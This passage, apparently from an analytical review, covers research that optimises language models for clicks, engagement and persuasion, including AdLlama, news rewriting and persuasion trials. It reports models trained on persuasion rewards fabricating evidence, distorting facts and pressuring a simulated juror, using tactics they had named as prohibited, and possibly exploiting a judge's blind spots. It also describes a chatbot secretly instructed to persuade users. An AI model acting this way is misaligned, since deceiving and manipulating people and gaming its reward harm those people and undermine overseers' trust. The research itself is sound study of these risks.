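$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The researchers also trained a model to predict click-through rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

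On new pairs, the reward model picked the better text only about 57% of the time. Noise in the click records probably explains some of the errors. If two texts had true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and Facebook showed each of them 2,000 times, the better one would get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect judge would often disagree with the records. Gao and colleagues showed that a weak reward model can still improve the text if its errors are mostly random.

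In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model $\pi_\phi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x),\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right]-\alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)\right].$$

The first term is the reward model's score for the new text. The second is the usual penalty, set by $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model. The third is a penalty of $\alpha$ for each token (a word or part of a word), which Jiang and colleagues added because the model tended to write overly long text. The formula has no term for whether a claim is true or whether anyone buys the product.

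The reward model's score kept rising during training, but after a while the text became irrelevant or repetitive, much as Gao and colleagues' experiments would predict. The researchers therefore picked a version from before the decline, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgments.

### Ten weeks on Facebook

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the better of the two imitation models. The test covered about 640,000 text variants. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher (p = 0.0296), roughly the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%. The margin of error puts the increase between less than 1% and about 13%. That estimate adjusts for past performance and other differences between advertisers. Without those adjustments, the gap was larger: total clicks divided by total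 showings gave 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the imitation model.

Advertisers with AdLlama also made 18.5% more variants, averaging 19.9 compared with 16.8. The number of advertisements they created and the number of times Facebook showed them did not clearly change. Jiang and colleagues take the extra variants as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions more. But more variants also give Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from that choice rather than better writing. The trial compared AdLlama only with an imitation model, so it doesn't show that AdLlama writes better than advertisers do.

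The delivery system also complicates the training data, because it uses an advertisement's text to predict who will respond. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues advertised a travel article on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom, with no other targeting. When the advertisement had no text, 62.7% of the people it reached were men. With text that a language model had written to appeal to women, the figure was 54.4%. The two texts in each pair used to train AdLlama's reward model had the same targeting settings but may have reached different people, so a text could have won partly because Meta showed it to people who click more often.

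### What a click records

Of the three goals, a click mainly reflects engagement, because it shows that something caught the reader's attention long enough to make them act. It is weak evidence even of engagement, since a visitor who closes the linked page at once and one who reads it for ten minutes each produce one click. A click is not propagation, because it doesn't show the advertisement to anyone new.

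A click is also poor evidence of persuasion. The platform records it before the linked page can persuade anyone. The advertisement's text might have changed the reader's mind, but people who already wanted the product also click. The platform also counts accidental clicks as successes, and it counts someone who reads the bookshop's advertisement and walks over on Saturday without clicking as a failure.

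The trial did not measure purchases, attitudes or sharing. It counted only "direct-response" advertisements, which ask for an immediate action, not brand advertisements, which are meant to raise awareness. AdLlama could have increased clicks without making people more likely to buy, much as the outrageous videos in Tucker's study drew views but persuaded less.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that organisations could use the same method to rewrite material for public campaigns, for example on vaccination. The choice of measure would then matter, because if a health agency rewarded clicks, an alarming headline could score as well as a reassuring one.

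### Why developers settle for clicks

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the click-through rate is usually a proxy for the true goal, the number of purchases per showing. They used clicks because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is a "far noisier metric".

Suppose 3% of showings lead to a click and one click in 50 leads to a purchase. Two thousand showings would then produce about 60 clicks but only about one purchase. If one text were 6.7% better than another, Facebook would have to show each about 60,000 times for the gap in clicks to reach twice its standard error, and about 3 million times for the gap in purchases to do the same. Few advertisements get that many showings, so a developer who trained on purchases instead of clicks would have to discard most of the 7 million pairs.

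Pinterest had the same problem with a model that selects advertisements rather than writing them. Yang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System*, tried training it on three signals. Training on purchases and other actions that advertisers want was unstable because there were too few examples. When they trained it on which advertisements had been shown, more of its choices passed the later stages of selection, but users engaged with them less. Training on clicks weighted by duration gave the best balance.

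A model can be trained on outcomes later than a click even when those outcomes are rare. The Chinese search company Baidu has trained a model to write advertisements that lead to a click and then to whatever the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, first built a predictor that learned from both clicks and these later outcomes. It could score every draft immediately, so the writing model did not have to wait for real customers to respond. In live use, the later outcomes were 9.19% more frequent than with an older production model. The increase was 5.25% for a model that had learned by imitation, partly from advertisements with many clicks.

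Rewarding the predicted success rate without also rewarding quality and diversity made the text worse. When Wang and colleagues added the predictor to simple rules on length and format, the predicted success rate rose from 0.128% to 0.450%. But a score for relevance, correctness and compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.66, and one for diversity from 0.48 to 0.21, as the model repeated the same phrases. The final system also rewarded quality and diversity, which restored both scores but left the predicted success rate at 0.203%. The same predictor supplied both the reward and these success rates, so some of the rise to 0.450% may have come from the model exploiting the predictor's mistakes.

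Even actual purchases would not measure persuasion, and the controlled surveys that do are slower and more expensive than counting clicks.

### More engaging news articles

Meta's trial recorded how many people clicked, but not what else changed in the text. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) looked at one possible side effect, political slant, in 13,508 widely shared *New York Times* articles from 2019 to 2021.

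A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each article from 1 to 10 for how engaging it was and, separately, for how polarising. The study did not use clicks or reading time. Human ratings of about 1,000 articles had a correlation of 0.65 with the model's scores for engagement and 0.72 for polarisation. The model's scores are thus a reasonable guide to how a reader would describe an article, but a weaker guide to what a reader would do. In a survey by El Fraihi and colleagues, men, women and young adults most often said they would engage with an advertisement that was not tailored to their group, yet in live tests that version did no better than the others. A high polarisation score also doesn't mean that an article changed anyone's opinion, because the score describes the text and not its effect.

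Articles that scored one point higher for engagement scored about 1.1 points higher for polarisation. The relationship was almost as strong after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for topic, so it does not arise only because politics is both engaging and divisive.

They then asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite every article to be more engaging. The average engagement score rose from 7.7 to 9.0. The average polarisation score also rose modestly, from 5.5 to 5.9, although they had not asked for more polarisation. Rewriting the articles to be less engaging lowered both scores to about 3.

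### Training for two objectives

Next, Cheng and colleagues trained an open model, Llama 3, to do the rewriting. They started by having it imitate the more engaging versions, then used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of texts without a separate reward model. It makes the better text of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, compared with the starting model. If $y_w$ is the more engaging version and $y_l$ the less engaging one, then

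$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

measures how far training has shifted the model towards the more engaging one. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the same function that turned AdLlama's scores into probabilities.

To control slant as well, the researchers trained a second model on pairs in which the less polarising version counted as better. From this they obtained a score $r_P$, which is higher for less polarising text. They then gave engagement a weight $w_E$ and low polarisation a weight $w_P$, adding up to 1, and minimised

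$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta\Delta-w_P\left[r_P(x,y_w)-r_P(x,y_l)\right]}{w_E}\right).$$

If the more engaging version is also more polarising, the difference in square brackets is negative. Subtracting it makes the fraction larger, as if the model had already partly learned the preference, so training pushes the model less towards the engaging version. The push is stronger if the more engaging version is less polarising. With $w_P=0$, the formula is the same as in ordinary preference training.

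The researchers tested both methods on articles that the models had not seen. The two-objective version gave engagement and polarisation equal weight. Two other language models, Gemini and Claude, scored 983 articles, and students gave 180 valid sets of ratings on a sample of 70. The table shows the average change from the original article.

| Judge | Engagement only: engagement | Engagement only: polarisation | Two objectives: engagement | Two objectives: polarisation |
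|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +2.57 | +1.75 | +2.13 | +0.80 |
| Claude | +1.49 | +1.15 | +1.82 | +0.88 |
| Students | +0.62 | +0.23 | +0.62 | −0.20 |

Gemini's scores suggest that the second objective prevented more than half of the increase in polarisation and reduced the gain in engagement by less than a fifth. Claude's scores show a smaller difference in polarisation and no loss of engagement. The students' ratings varied so much that neither method's change in polarisation is distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two methods is less likely to be due to chance.

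One article reported that senators could not get the coronavirus tests that White House staff received. The model trained only for engagement opened with "a startling revelation" and "a chilling message", and questioned the integrity of Donald Trump's claim that anyone could get a test. The two-objective model's version had the headline "Senators Left in the Dark While the White House Shines" and focused more on unequal access. Across the test articles, the two-objective model used less provocative language and was more balanced. Provocative language and balance were closely tied to polarisation but only weakly to engagement, which depended more on a strong opening and a good narrative.

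Changing the weights was a fairly blunt way to control slant, since moving $w_P$ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered polarisation by about 0.6 points but engagement by about 1.1. Starting from a model trained to imitate less polarising rewrites worked better for a publisher that wanted more neutral articles. Two-objective training from that starting point cut polarisation by 0.78 points compared with the originals and left engagement almost unchanged.

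Cheng and colleagues also trained models to target a particular political slant, using news reports from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A model trained only to prefer left-leaning text moved centrist reports 1.29 points to the left. When the researchers gave right-leaning text equal weight, the shift was 0.16 points. They had not trained either model for engagement, but Gemini rated both sets of rewrites as more engaging than the originals, by 1.50 points for the left-leaning model and 0.62 for the balanced one.

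## Language models trained to change minds

A platform can count clicks automatically, but researchers have to ask people questions to find out whether a text changed their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected enough answers to use them as training data. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

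### Measuring a change of belief

Each participant answered three questions rating their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the position with a language model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. Participants needed only two turns to earn their fee, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

A control group answered the same rating questions but had no persuasive conversation. A model's effect is the average final rating of the people who talked to it minus the control group's average. If those averages are 60 and 51, the effect is 9 points.

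Conversation turned out to matter. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message.

### Choosing each reply by its predicted effect

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of the conversations to predict how much a participant's belief would change, and used that prediction as a reward. Participants had given ratings only at the beginning and end, but the reward model learned to make the prediction from a conversation cut off at any point. The researchers then used the model for best-of-n sampling, the method Chai had used to keep people talking. At each turn, the model scored at least 12 possible replies, and the highest-scoring one was used.

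The researchers also tried supervised training, in which a model imitates about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They tested both methods on a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, an open model. Only the reward model clearly helped. It raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made the small model at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

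The table compares these gains with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of the older one | 3.50 |
| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 |
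| Information about the user | 0.43 |
| Supervised training on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |

The reward model may have helped commercial models less because their drafts were too similar for choosing between them to matter much. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference between them must come mostly from OpenAI's later training, whatever its purpose.

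Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found a different pattern. They first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive text. They then used supervised training to teach it to imitate persuasive arguments, followed by preference training on pairs of arguments, which favored the one that had changed readers' ratings more. After each stage, they tested the model on 835 Americans, who read texts on ten issues. Supervised training increased the change in attitude by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference training added 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

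This does not show that preference training is useless for persuasion. The last stage reused data from the supervised stage, so the model had little new to learn from it. With about 175 people in each group, the study could also have missed a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. The benefit of supervised training may partly reflect a low starting point, since it was measured against a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites.

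The experiment may not have been very sensitive either. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did, whereas 200-word GPT-4o messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had an effect of about 7 points. The larger study is therefore better evidence on which method works, though it tested a reward model that selects replies rather than preference training.

### More claims and less accuracy

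Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the user's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens at length before arguing, were both less effective than the plain instruction.

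The researchers then used one language model to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and a second, with web search, to rate their accuracy. The second model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

The number of claims explains only part of the reward model's effect. With open models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. It probably also selected better claims, or better ways of presenting them.

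About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and 78% otherwise. Using the reward model with open models lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Supervised training raised it by 4.9 points without making the models clearly more persuasive. In the conversations that combined the most persuasive settings, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

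The false claims seem to have been a side effect. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to supply 25 facts in a few minutes probably runs out of reliable ones. Rewarding belief change does not correct this, because a false claim receives the same reward as an equally persuasive true one.

### A prosecutor rewarded for convincing the juror

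In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small open models by reinforcement learning, rather than just choosing among drafts. A larger language model served as the listener.

They built a game from the records of 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The model in training plays the prosecutor. It receives a list of the evidence and has three turns to convince a juror, who reports the probability of voting to convict after each turn. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The reward is

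$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's first and last probabilities and $r_f$ is a bonus for writing in the correct format.

Qwen3-4B, one of the small models, raised the stubborn juror's probability by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after 100 training steps, almost the maximum of 0.9. The number of claims it fabricated rose from about one per game to more than six. In a murder case that followed a ghost scare in Hammersmith, for example, the model claimed, with no basis in the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. It also distorted real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

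The model showed the same behavior in two games it was not trained on, one in which it tried to get a buyer to view a house and another in which it tried to get a patient to eat better.

Fabrication was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, even after Wei and colleagues adjusted for the strength of the case and the prompt. In the political conversations, by contrast, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The fixed list of evidence may explain the difference. A model arguing about immigration can always find another true fact, but a prosecutor who has used the whole list can add evidence only by inventing it. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes, so the reward did not specifically favour lying, though it did nothing to discourage it.

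Not every fabrication was deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether the claims they had invented were true, the models often said yes. They made this mistake more often after training, and more often while still playing the prosecutor.

The result also depends on a gullible listener. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had already rewarded models for moving a simulated listener, using the theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which the listener starts with an accurate belief $\mu_0$ and knows how the speaker decides what to reveal. The listener's later belief $\mu$ must then satisfy $\mathbb{E}[\mu]=\mu_0$, so messages that raise it in some cases must be balanced by messages that lower it in others. The stubborn juror's starting belief was set by instruction rather than estimated, so good evidence could justify some of the rise. But invented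 evidence works only on a listener who doesn't account for the chance that it is invented.

### Penalising the tactics

To reduce unacceptable tactics, Wei and colleagues gave the model definitions of 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable ones, and in some versions also trained it on 614 example games that used only acceptable tactics. Both helped at first, but training on the outcome soon undid most of the improvement. The model sometimes correctly identified the prohibited tactics in its written reasoning, then used them anyway. After being trained to recognise fabrications, it did so nearly perfectly but still used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

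The best results came from combining the definitions and examples with a penalty:

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f-0.3\sum_k x_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if a language model acting as judge finds unacceptable tactic $k$ anywhere in the game, and 0 otherwise. Three such tactics would carry a penalty of 0.9, equal to the largest possible rise in the stubborn juror's belief. With examples written by the stronger model GPT-5.4-mini, this training cut Qwen3-4B's use of unacceptable tactics by 72%. Qwen3-4B's effect on the juror still grew by 31%, compared with about 75% after training on the outcome alone.

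The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced false or distorted claims. One reason may be that $x_k$ counts each tactic only once per game, so a prosecutor who has invented one fact can invent more without increasing the penalty. Wei and colleagues also used the same language model as the juror, the judge during training and the judge in the final test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge fails to detect.

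### Debaters, canvassers and the speed of a machine

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a language model has an advantage over a person because it writes faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having people and commercial models argue for the same political positions in text chats. The models had no special training for the task and were only instructed to use information.

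The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, fundraisers who canvass for a living, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | How much more the AI models achieved |
|---|---|---|
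| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI, reviewing their old conversations and seeing what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

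The AI models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with the restricted AI had as many turns, so the lead did not come from longer conversations. But the restriction changed both length and speed, and could have affected more than the number of claims.

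Accuracy again mattered little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of that partner's claims were false.

The researchers also measured donations of real money. Participants talked to an AI model or a canvasser about the charity Save the Children and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

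### How much of the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

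So most of the change fades, but some of the AI's effect outlasts any wish to please the researchers on the day. The fading also matters for training because the reward model learned from ratings that people gave immediately after the conversation. An argument forgotten within days counted as much as one remembered for a year. A health agency that wanted lasting change would need to collect its labels months later, from the people who agreed to come back.

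### Eight weeks of passing remarks

People in these experiments discussed a political issue because researchers paid them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The chatbot could add a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, when the user was already discussing a related topic such as jobs or taxes.

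Other participants used an ordinary chatbot throughout the study. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The covert remarks shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, but the more precise three-question scale gives some evidence of a real, though very small, effect.

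The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If 60% of that effect faded within a month, as in the GPT-4o experiment, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, which is still four times the covert effect.

Frequent contact with the chatbot did not make up for weak arguments through repetition, because the topic rarely came up. Each person in the covert group had about 65 conversations over the eight weeks, but only about two of them mentioned basic income. Four in ten people never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to make it come up more often. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one, so eight weeks of covert contact contained only about half as much argument as the single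 open conversation.

The experiment is strong evidence that familiarity and regular use cannot replace an argument, but weaker evidence about the effect of repetition. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but their views moved no further. That range is too narrow to show what 20 remarks would do, and nobody received the full argument every week.

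When remarks are this far apart, the effect of one may also fade before the next arrives. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who'd had one in the week before. Velez and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive.

A second test makes it unlikely that the chatbot was just bad at covert persuasion. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it and secretly told it to speak positively about social media to some of them. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The chatbot could therefore persuade people without revealing its motive when the conversation was about the subject it was promoting.

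### Disagreeing, and knowing when to stop

Rewarding a model for changing beliefs gives it an incentive to disagree with the user, because someone who already agrees completely can't move any further. In the most persuasive conversations of the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 15.9 points overall but 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Training for engagement gives a chatbot more incentive to agree with those people, since most users like sycophancy up to a point.

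Velez and colleagues found signs of this conflict when they generated an openly persuasive reply to each of 437 opening messages from the covert conversations. A reward model that predicts which replies users prefer scored the original, covert reply higher in 67% of cases, and in 80% of the cases where the open reply mentioned basic income. Training a model on such scores would discourage the open argument that changed minds. Even users who received the covert remarks found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages during the study.

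The two goals also value time differently. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, rewarded a model after every turn for the change in a simulated listener's openness to a proposal. If $B_t$ is the listener's openness after turn $t$, the rewards over a conversation of $T$ turns add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{B_t-B_{t-1}}{2}=\frac{B_T-B_0}{2}.$$

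All the intermediate values cancel, so a conversation that persuades the listener in three turns gets the same reward as one that takes ten. A reward for each extra message would favour the longer conversation.

However, the formula does not penalise unnecessary turns, so it gives a model no incentive to stop either. When Liu and colleagues used this reward alone, the simulated listeners became more open, but only 19% fully accepted the proposal. The model had little incentive to ask for a decision. Adding a reward for the final outcome raised full acceptance to 52.5%. In the experiments with people, either the participants or a turn limit ended the conversation, so they cannot show whether a model would learn to stop once a person's view had changed.

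None of these studies measured whether people repeated an argument to anyone else. Velez and colleagues came closest, asking users whether they would recommend the chatbot to a friend. Those who had received covert persuasion were slightly less willing, but recommending a chatbot is different from passing on its opinion of basic income. A reward based on one listener's belief does not increase when the argument reaches a second listener, so it does not favour arguments that are easy to retell. A conversation with 37 factual claims might change someone's mind but leave them little they could repeat to a friend.

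## Models trained on simulated audiences: when the label and the reward differ

Few research groups can pay tens of thousands of people to rate what a model writes. A simulated audience is a cheap substitute, and can be either a language model playing human readers, like Wei and colleagues' juror, or a mathematical model of reader behavior. Researchers who build one also choose what to call the reward it produces, and researchers have used "engagement" and "persuasion" for rewards that measure something else.

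### Twenty film characters and two texts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for three tasks. Each model has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training changes. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics products from their Amazon descriptions, short campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

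The model wrote two texts for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o-mini then read each pair 20 times, each time in the role of a different film character, such as Dorothy from Kansas. In each role, it wrote down some thoughts about the texts and chose one of them.

El and Zou used these verdicts in two ways. The first, rejection fine-tuning, is rejection sampling with two drafts. They trained the model to imitate the text that most characters chose, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. Their other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict each character's thoughts. If $m_y$ is the winning text for source $a$, and $t_i$ is what character $i$ thought of the two texts $m_1$ and $m_2$, text feedback minimises

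$$-\log\pi(m_y\mid a)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log\pi(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2).$$

The first term alone is rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou set $\lambda$ to 1. A choice alone doesn't show which part of a pitch worked, but written comments might.

### Gains and harms together

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to flag harmful texts. The table gives the results for text feedback. A trained model no better than the original would win 50% of the choices.

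| Task and harm | Qwen: choices won | Qwen: texts flagged | Llama: choices won | Llama: texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | 53.0% | 26.69% → 29.87% | 54.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Elections: "disinformation" | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5% | 1.60% → 1.86% | 52.4% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
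| Social media: "disinformation" | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's rate fell by 28.9%, although its posts also became more popular with the characters. Rejection fine-tuning produced the same pattern, in which disinformation rose for Qwen and fell for Llama while all the other harms increased.

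Here, a text counted as "disinformation" only if GPT-4o found numbers in it that were not in the source, so an invented quotation would not have counted. For example, an article about a bombing in Quetta reported at least 78 deaths, and one trained model wrote 80.

The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing gains and harms from different training runs. The 6.3% increase in sales came from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the gain came from Llama and the harms from Qwen.

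Several of the harms are also too rare to measure well. Qwen's rise in misrepresentation was about four extra pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This audience also chose the trained models' text more often than the originals', and populist language and misrepresentation again rose for both models. Invented numbers in campaign speeches did not rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. On social media, invented numbers rose in only one of the four trained models.

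In those repeat experiments, the untrained Qwen put invented numbers in 2.70% of its posts, compared with 1.66% in the main experiments. The audience cannot affect a model before training, so differences of about a percentage point can arise without any audience effect. The increase from 17 posts to 49 is too large to dismiss as this kind of variation, but it comes from one model and should not be read as a general rate.

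El and Zou's results support the claim that some harms often become more common when texts are rewarded for being chosen. This is weaker than their conclusion that optimising for competitive success "consistently erodes alignment". The reward does nothing to discourage these harms because the characters had no instruction to check a text against its source.

### One reward with three names

El and Zou report the gains as sales, vote share and engagement. They told the characters to choose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for, or the post they would "like". In each case, the reward depended on whether most of the 20 characters preferred the text to a rival text.

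Both texts in a pair were also about the same product, candidate or article. A speech could win the "election" by beating another speech for the same candidate, so the result does not show that it would take votes from an opponent. In the sales task, every shopper had to buy one of the two products, so a better pitch could raise its share of purchases but not the total number.

None of the tasks directly measures attention, belief change or copying. The characters had to read both posts, gave no opinion of the product or candidate beforehand, and had nobody to pass a post on to. People may well spend longer on posts they prefer, or share them more often, but the experiment cannot show whether they do.

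El and Zou checked the sales result with people. They showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulation's 55.9%. The result is less certain than El and Zou calculated, because they treated the 925 answers as independent even though each person gave about 24 of them. It is still good evidence that the training produced pitches people prefer. But the participants spent no money, and El and Zou did not run a similar check for speeches or posts.

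### An "engagement" reward that counts spread

*Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models* (Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model of a social network as the audience. Each simulated user has a fixed opinion on a topic, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). A small language model, Gemma-2B, completes a sentence such as "Cats are the most…" and posts the result from one account. Another program scores how positive the text is, also from 0 to 1.

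A follower who sees the post engages with it if its score is within 0.2 of their own opinion. That follower's own followers then see it and face the same test, and the process continues until nobody new engages. If $|A|$ is the number of users who have engaged by then, and $f$ is a readability score, the reward is

$$R=\sqrt{f\,|A|}.$$

Reaching four times as many users therefore doubles the reward. The readability score is meant to keep the text fluent, but it is the school grade a reader needs to understand the text, so it favours more complicated writing.

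Coppolillo and colleagues call $|A|$ engagement. For example, suppose the posting account has one follower, Ana, whose opinion is 0.5, and Ana has ten followers whose opinions are all 0.8. A post that scores 0.8 exactly matches the opinions of ten of the eleven people, but it is too far from Ana's. She ignores it, so the others never see it and nobody engages. A post that scores 0.65 is close enough to everyone's opinion that all eleven engage.

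The reward therefore measures propagation, because it depends on whether each user exposes the next. El and Zou's method would have shown the posts to all eleven people directly, and the post that scored 0.8 would probably have won.

The simulation treats engaging with a post and passing it on as a single event, so it has no users who read a post with interest but don't share it. Opinions never change in the simulation, so it can't model persuasion, and a post that challenges its audience gets no reward.

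Training worked well by this measure. Gemma-2B learned to write positively for networks whose users liked the topic and negatively for those whose users disliked it, and it usually came close to the maximum possible spread. In negative, neutral and mixed networks it beat much larger models, including GPT-4o. But those models were given only the opening words and no information about the users' opinions, so the comparison mainly shows the value of learning about an audience.

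Gemma-2B learned how positive to sound, because positivity and readability were the only features of a text that affected its reward. Facebook posts that included "Please post this as your status" were copied more often, but in this network the phrase would have made no difference unless it changed how positive the text sounded. Coppolillo and colleagues report that a post's length had no relation to its spread, but length could matter in their simulation only by changing the positivity score.

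They also used networks of real X users who had posted about Brexit and about Italy's 2016 constitutional referendum. To check the simulation, they compared the predicted number of engaged users with the actual number of retweets for the most successful Brexit tweets. The two were correlated, but the simulation overestimated the spread. It predicted that 49% of the 7,589 users in the Brexit network would engage with one real pro-Remain tweet. A reward like this may help to rank posts by mood, but it cannot predict how far a post will spread.

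### PersuasionBench and what a like shows

PersuasionBench is a set of tests based on real users' behavior, but it measures likes. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) built it from 168 million tweets by companies in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They discarded replies, very short tweets, tweets with fewer than four likes, and accounts that often posted news or tweeted more than ten times a day.

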